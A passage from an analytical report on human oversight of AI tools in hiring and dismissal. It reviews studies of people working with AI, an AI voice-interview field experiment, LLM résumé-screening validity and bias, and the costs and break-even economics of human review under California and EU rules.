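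Collins also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described one tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The wording alone might have changed how hard people worked. The experiment is not a good reason for an employer to buy a worse tool, since even the recruiters who worked hardest did no better than the 75% tool would have done alone.

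### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Later evidence suggests that these recruiters were fairly typical. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

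The result depended strongly on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
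|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species. People who can't recognise a fake review have little basis for rejecting the AI's answer, and will reject some correct answers.

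Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so some of the data may contain errors. But the agreement between two almost entirely separate sets of studies makes the main result more convincing.

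Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The idea is still useful for employers, because at a typical checkpoint a reviewer repeats a judgment the tool has already made.

### AI interviews followed by human decisions

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested one such division of labour in real hiring. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 it randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The AI asked questions from the same guide as the recruiters and adapted its follow-ups, but did not recommend anyone. A human recruiter always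 reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to offer a job.

| Result | AI interview compared with human interview |
|---|---|
| Job offers | 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% (12% more) |
| Applicants who started the job | 18% more |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 17% more |

Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 48% had predicted worse retention. Recruiters do not seem to have made more offers by becoming less selective, since among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be in the job after a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the hired workers were no less productive. They attribute the gains to more consistent interviews that collected more relevant information.

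Some of the benefit might also come from separating the interviewer from the judge. Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but they took no part in the AI interviews they judged. The experiment did not test this, because no recruiter judged an interview that another had conducted.

After AI interviews, recruiters gave less weight to their interview scores and more to the language test. They took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical problems occurred in 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles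 best.

The experiment shows that an employer can automate a large part of hiring and still leave the reviewer a decision of her own. Because the AI made no decisions, the experiment doesn't show whether the recruiters decided better than an AI would have.

### How valid are language models at screening résumés?

The job test in the 15 firms had a record of predicting how long people stayed, but an employer that asks a general-purpose language model to rank résumés may have no such record to rely on. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to begin measuring how well a model does this. They generated pairs of résumés for 186 real job adverts. In each pair, one candidate was clearly better because they had either a required qualification that the other lacked or an extra skill that the advert preferred.

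Many of the nine models tested chose the better candidate less than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 got 96% right. Larger and newer models generally did better, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

A tool that is wrong 4% of the time leaves a reviewer little to correct, so by the earlier inequality even a 5% rate of wrongful overrides would do net harm. But these pairs are a minimum test. A model that ranks a candidate with five listed skills above one with four may still predict job performance poorly. The models also had difficulty rating equally qualified candidates as equal, so a reviewer should give little weight to the order of similar candidates.

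A selection method can also work well on average but poorly for some applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to choose résumés they wrote themselves. The researchers had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, then choose between versions of the same résumé. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés.

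An employer can check for this bias by giving its tool the same work history written once by a person and once by a model, and seeing which version it ranks higher. The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Xu and colleagues cut it by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who had written the résumé, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

Reviewers may be more useful for checking whether a résumé is accurate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims in résumés, although some subtle errors remained. Recruiters can also phone a former employer to get evidence that a model can't get from the résumé alone.

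### Why deference should depend on measured validity

How often a reviewer should override a tool depends on how accurate each of them is at the particular task. Suppose an employer tests both on 200 old applications with known outcomes. If the tool is right on 85% of them and recruiters on 70%, the recruiter will be wrong in most disagreements and should need a strong reason to override the tool. If the tool is right on only 60%, the employer should rely mainly on the recruiters, and might do better without the tool.

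The figures apply only to the job and the applicants the employer tested. A test that predicts how long call-centre staff stay may be useless for choosing their team leaders. After a language model is updated, its old results may no longer hold. An employer that has not measured a tool's validity has no good reason to tell reviewers to defer to it.

Old cases leave out the people the employer rejected, so the employer could also interview or hire a few low-rated applicants at random and see how they do. To study overrides, Hoffman and colleagues needed only data that many firms already hold: applicants' ratings, who hired whom and how long each person stayed. An employer with enough hires could run the same comparison each year. Seeded test cases can supplement it, but they measure whether reviewers notice planted errors, not whether reviewers can predict who will succeed.

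The comparison should also separate overrides by reason. A manager who overrides the tool because a candidate "seemed more motivated" is relying on her own prediction when the tool's may be better. If she overrides it because it did not count the candidate's nursing qualification, she is correcting a factual error, which even a tool with an excellent average record can make. She may be right nearly every time she corrects a fact and no better than chance when she relies on her own prediction.

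### Reasons to keep a power to override

An employer might conclude that it should stop managers from overriding a tool that predicts better than they do. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion as one option, particularly for managers who override often, but warn that this could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of good ones. The strongest objection is that employers owe people other things besides accuracy.

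A human reviewer can listen to an explanation. Even if the warehouse tool is right about 97 of every 100 workers it flags, it could still wrongly flag a worker on medical leave. She could clear up the mistake in one sentence if somebody had the authority to act on it. She has a stronger claim to be heard than an applicant who merely disagrees with a prediction, because she has information the tool lacks.

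The law can also forbid employers from acting on an accurate prediction. If pregnant applicants leave a job sooner on average, a test that picked up signs of pregnancy might predict tenure better, but an employer that rejected people on that basis would be discriminating. The test would still look successful if judged by how long hires stay, so someone who knows the law has to be able to reject its results.

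Employers may also have other aims, such as a better gender balance, which Kaya and Bogers give as a reason for human oversight. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which adding a human manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. This is a reason to offer a review, but it doesn't show that the review corrects mistakes, because a symbolic one might please applicants just as much.

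Finally, someone has to answer for the decision, as the Amsterdam court expected of Uber. If an employer forbids overrides to make hiring more accurate, its hiring decisions may also count as automated under the GDPR or California's privacy regulations, which would bring legal duties.

But managers who can override test results can also use that power to discriminate. In the 15 firms, whenever a manager hired a favourite rated yellow, an applicant rated green could lose the place without knowing that anything unusual had happened. A right to explain oneself to a reviewer does not help an applicant who loses out because the reviewer prefers somebody else.

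An employer can let managers override the tool and still control how they do it. A simple cap on overrides would work badly, because a manager who had reached it could not help the next worker whose medical leave was missing from the data. If the employer's own figures show that a manager's hires do worse when she overrides a well-tested tool, it can ask a second person to approve her overrides of predictions and still let her cancel a flag that the records contradict without that approval.

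## What the checks cost and how employers can limit the cost

Every kind of check takes staff time, including having a second person approve overrides. Official estimates of the cost of AI rules leave out most of this time. They cover software changes, notices and public enforcement, but none includes the time a reviewer needs per decision multiplied by the number of decisions.

### California's estimate for its privacy regulations

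Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that a business would spend $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year to comply with California's draft rules on automated decisions. They assumed 4 to 6 hours of work a day for 60 working days, at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour. Much of this work was extending systems that businesses already had for other privacy requests. The calculation has no separate item for people who review decisions.

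The economists did not know how many businesses the rules would cover, so they averaged three scenarios ranging from 13,082 to 52,326 businesses. They got a first-year total cost of $835 million for all kinds of automated decisions, not only those about jobs.

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rules to their present scope. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that the rules cover 5,233 businesses and will cost them $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year each. The agency assumed that 10% of businesses would be covered, relying on its own "knowledge and expertise". The estimate excludes employers that add enough human review to stay outside the rules, so it omits their spending on reviewers, which could be large.

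The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives higher costs for a typical business, up to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year afterwards. Those figures cover the whole package of regulations, and most of the cost comes from cybersecurity audits.

*Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), a critique commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the 2024 assessment left out the largest costs, such as running a non-automated process for each decision from which people can opt out. It also pointed out that the assessment's wage figures excluded benefits and overtime, which add 30% or more. Both criticisms are fair. If applicants can opt out of a résumé screener, somebody has to read their résumés. But the critique did not estimate the cost of that work separately, and the final rules cover far fewer businesses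 than the draft it criticised.

The California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the assessment's method but questioned its projections for state revenue and investment. CalChamber later called the agency's economic analysis of the regulations "paper-thin".

The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from fewer cybercrimes. Behnke and colleagues had no data to value the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so the official figures can't show whether human review is worth its cost.

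### The fiscal analyses of SB 7 and SB 947

*SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a fiscal analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, covers what the bill would cost the state. As employers, state agencies would have to send notices, check their use of tools and handle appeals. Nobody knew how many agencies used such tools, so the committee gave only an illustration. If ten agencies each hired two people at $150,000 each, including benefits, the cost would be $3 million a year.

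The Labor Commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 enforcing SB 7 in the first year. That would cover a few dozen complaints, which the committee thought was probably too few for a state with nearly 17 million employees.

In *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected enforcement of the successor bill to cost at least millions of dollars a year, and put the cost of running a courtroom at about $10,500 a day. The committee did not estimate employers' costs, and its analysis dates from May 2026, before the legislature dropped the requirement for an independent investigation. The California Farm Bureau objected in *Farm Bureau-Opposed Employment Technology Bills Advance* (2026) that the bill would impose significant compliance duties and legal liability on employers, even for many low-risk tools.

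### The EU's figure for human oversight

Only the EU's estimate has a separate figure for human oversight. The think tank CEPS and two partners produced it in late 2020 as part of the research behind the AI Act's impact assessment. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts oversight at €7,764 for an AI system worth €170,000, or 4.6% of its value:

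- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time;
- €500 for software;
- €864 for 27 hours of administrative work at €32 an hour, including eight hours for staff training.

This figure depends on the price of the system, not on how many people it assesses, so an employer that screened 500 applicants with a €170,000 tool would have the same estimated cost as one that screened 500,000 applicants with the same tool. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful. They also did not distinguish companies that build tools from those that use them. Some businesses told them that €32 an hour was too low, but they kept it as an EU average.

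The public dispute was about the Act's total cost. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the team behind the study, says the centre was wrong to apply a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending. The team had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that only companies that met none of the requirements already would bear the full 17%.

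The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The centre included them, while Commission staff said that most AI developers already had one. CEPS put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, but the duty falls on the tool's provider, not on an employer that only uses it. None of these arguments was a test of the €7,764 figure.

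### Pricing the reviewers' time

In a hypothetical example, a tool decides whether each of 10,000 applicants meets a job's minimum requirements. Reviewing every output would take about 167 hours at one minute each, or 1,667 at ten minutes. The table shows what each would cost at the Californian wages for early 2023 that Behnke and colleagues used.

| Reviewer | Hourly cost | One minute each | Ten minutes each |
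|---|---|---|---|
| Office or administrative worker | $25.91 | $4,318 | $43,183 |
| Compliance officer | $42.67 | $7,112 | $71,117 |
| Compliance officer, plus 30% for benefits | $55.47 | $9,245 | $92,452 |
| Lawyer | $100.61 | $16,768 | $167,683 |

A compliance officer's pay is probably the closest to a recruiter's, so the calculations below use $55.47 an hour.

The time a real review takes is hard to estimate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters averaged 30 seconds or less per application, but they were making a much narrower judgment. In the Philippine hiring experiment, reviews took about twice as long when an AI had conducted the interview.

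No employer seems to have published how long its reviewers spend on each output, how often they override the tool and how much the reviews delay decisions. Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides in 15 firms, but their figure is not the rate of wrongful overrides. Employers could collect all three figures cheaply by recording when a reviewer opens and closes a case and whether she changed the output.

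### Training, records and delay

The 40-case training exercise described earlier might take each reviewer eight hours, including feedback. Training 20 reviewers would then cost about $8,900, less than a tenth of the cost of the ten-minute reviews. The trainer's time and the preparation of the cases would be extra.

Record-keeping takes more time as the number of cases grows. If a reviewer spends one minute writing a note for each application, the notes take another 167 hours. That doubles the time needed for a one-minute review but adds only 10% to a ten-minute one. An employer short of time may be tempted to drop the notes from its quickest reviews, which would be the hardest to defend in court.

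Reviews also delay decisions. Five recruiters who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews would need just over a week for the one-minute version and about 11 weeks for the ten-minute version. By then, many good applicants would have taken other jobs. In a disciplinary case, a week's delay may do little harm if the worker stays on full pay, but it can be costly for her if she is suspended without pay.

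Testing whether a check works also costs money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and tests with real people, which take far more resources. An employer can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has had training and has the authority to override the AI, but only a test with known answers can show how many errors the reviewer catches.

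### The break-even condition

The earlier inequality compared the number of errors that reviewers fix with the number they create. To decide whether a check is worth paying for, an employer also needs to know what the errors and the reviews cost. The expected loss from the errors caught must exceed the expected loss from the errors introduced plus the cost of review:

c × e × N × L₁ > w × (1 − e) × N × L₂ + R

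As before, c is the catch rate, e the tool's error rate, w the wrongful override rate and N the number of outputs. L₁ is the average loss avoided when reviewers catch an error, L₂ is the average loss caused when they introduce one, and R is the total cost of review, including training, records and delay.

Suppose the tool is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and every error costs the same. The table compares a quick review with a thorough one, using invented catch rates and counting only the reviewers' time as the cost of each review.

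| | One minute each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| Errors introduced | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |
| Net reduction in errors | 20 | 420 |
| Cost of review | $9,245 | $92,452 |
| Loss per error needed to break even | $462 | $220 |

The quick review costs a tenth as much as the thorough one, but it removes so few errors that it is worse value. If an average error costs $300, the thorough review saves the employer about $34,000, while the quick one loses the employer about $3,000.

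The result also depends on whose losses are counted. When a tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer loses whatever she would have contributed beyond what the person hired instead contributes, which may be very little. The applicant loses a chance at a job, and the employer rarely pays for that unless she sues. An employer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on reviewing rejections than would be best for the employer and applicants together.

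The employer's own losses from a wrongful dismissal are usually large enough to justify a careful review. Suppose a replacement costs $8,000 to recruit and train, and 6% of wrongly dismissed workers bring claims that cost the employer $200,000 on average. The expected loss per wrongful dismissal is then $8,000 + 0.06 × $200,000 = $20,000.

If the tool flags 100 workers for dismissal in a year, reviewing each flag for half an hour costs about $2,800 in total. Suppose reviewers wrongly cancel four of 80 correct flags, and keeping each of those four workers costs the employer $2,000. The check then costs about $10,800, which preventing one wrongful dismissal would cover.

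The civil penalty under SB 947 gives employers a weaker reason to review. Skipping a half-hour review saves about $28, so a $500 penalty alone outweighs the saving only if the employer expects to pay it for more than about one in 18 skipped reviews. The possibility of punitive damages strengthens the incentive, but investigations will probably be rare.

### Reviewing only some of the outputs

An employer can reduce the cost by choosing which outputs to review. Suppose the tool passes 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants and rejects 6,000. It makes 1,000 errors, rejecting 600 qualified people and passing 400 unqualified ones. The employer might also consider reviewing the 1,500 applicants who scored near the cut-off, who include people from both the passed and rejected groups and account for 300 of the errors.

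The table assumes that every review takes ten minutes, catches 60% of the errors it covers and makes 2% of the correct outputs wrong. For the last design, it also assumes that the second tool is wrong about 10% of applicants, like the first, but that the two tools' mistakes are unrelated.

| Outputs reviewed | Number | Cost | Net reduction in errors | Errors it misses by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
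| All | 10,000 | $92,452 | 420 | None |
| Rejections | 6,000 | $55,471 | 252 | Unqualified people the tool passed |
| Scores near the cut-off | 1,500 | $13,868 | 156 | Confident errors, far from the cut-off |
| Random sample | 200 | $1,849 | 8 | Nearly all individual errors |
| Cases where two tools disagree | 1,800 | $16,641 | 522 | Errors both tools make |

**Reviewing only rejections** protects the people whom a mistake would hurt most, but in this example it costs about $220 per error removed, as much as reviewing everything. It can't catch a wrongly favoured candidate, such as someone whose licence has expired. If there are few interview places, that person may take one from a qualified applicant.

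Reviewing only scores near the cut-off is cheap, and it works well if the tool's errors are mostly small misjudgments but badly if the tool lacks data. The warehouse worker's score was 2.4 points below the cut-off, so a reviewer who checked every score within three points would see her case. If she had been on leave for 12 of her 20 shifts instead of six, her score would have been 73.6, outside that range, and nobody would have checked it. The more leave the tool fails to record, the less likely this design is to catch the mistake.

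Correcting an error near the cut-off may also matter less than correcting one far from it. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off may be almost equally good, while a nurse whom the tool ranked at the bottom because it did not recognise her qualification could be the best person for the job.

Checking a random sample of outputs leaves almost all errors uncorrected, but it can reveal faults that the other designs would miss. If a fault affects 1% of outputs, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one example. If it affects only 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. The reviewer must still recognise the fault, so sampled cases should be reviewed more slowly and carefully than would be practical for every case.

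**Disagreement between two methods.** Reviewing only the outputs on which two tools disagree removes more errors than reviewing everything. Reviewers still see 900 of the first tool's 1,000 errors but only 900 of its 9,000 correct outputs, so they have far fewer chances to change a correct output to a wrong one. The advantage could shrink if the second tool's opinion makes reviewers too willing to override the first.

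The net reduction also shrinks if the tools make the same mistakes. If the second tool repeats half of the first tool's errors, reviewers see only 500 of those errors, and the net reduction falls from 522 to 290. Two language models built on the same base model could easily share errors, and two attendance tools that read the same time clock would both miss the medical leave. A simple rule that compares absences with the leave system would be a better second method than another sophisticated model that uses the same data. The table also leaves out the price of the second tool.

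It makes sense for an employer to start by checking a random sample, because it doesn't yet know where the errors are. If most are near the cut-off, checking only borderline cases may be enough. If most come from missing records, the employer needs a second source of data. It should keep checking a small random sample afterwards, since checks on selected cases won't reveal new errors elsewhere.

The law limits how selective an employer can be about which decisions to review. Reviewing only a sample of dismissals would not satisfy SB 947 if the employer relies primarily on the tool, and job rejections that nobody reviews may count as automated decisions under the GDPR or California's privacy regulations.

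Correcting a fault at its source can save more than any of these designs. For example, once a reviewer finds that records of approved leave never reach the attendance tool, the employer can connect the tool to the leave system and stop paying reviewers to find the same mistake.
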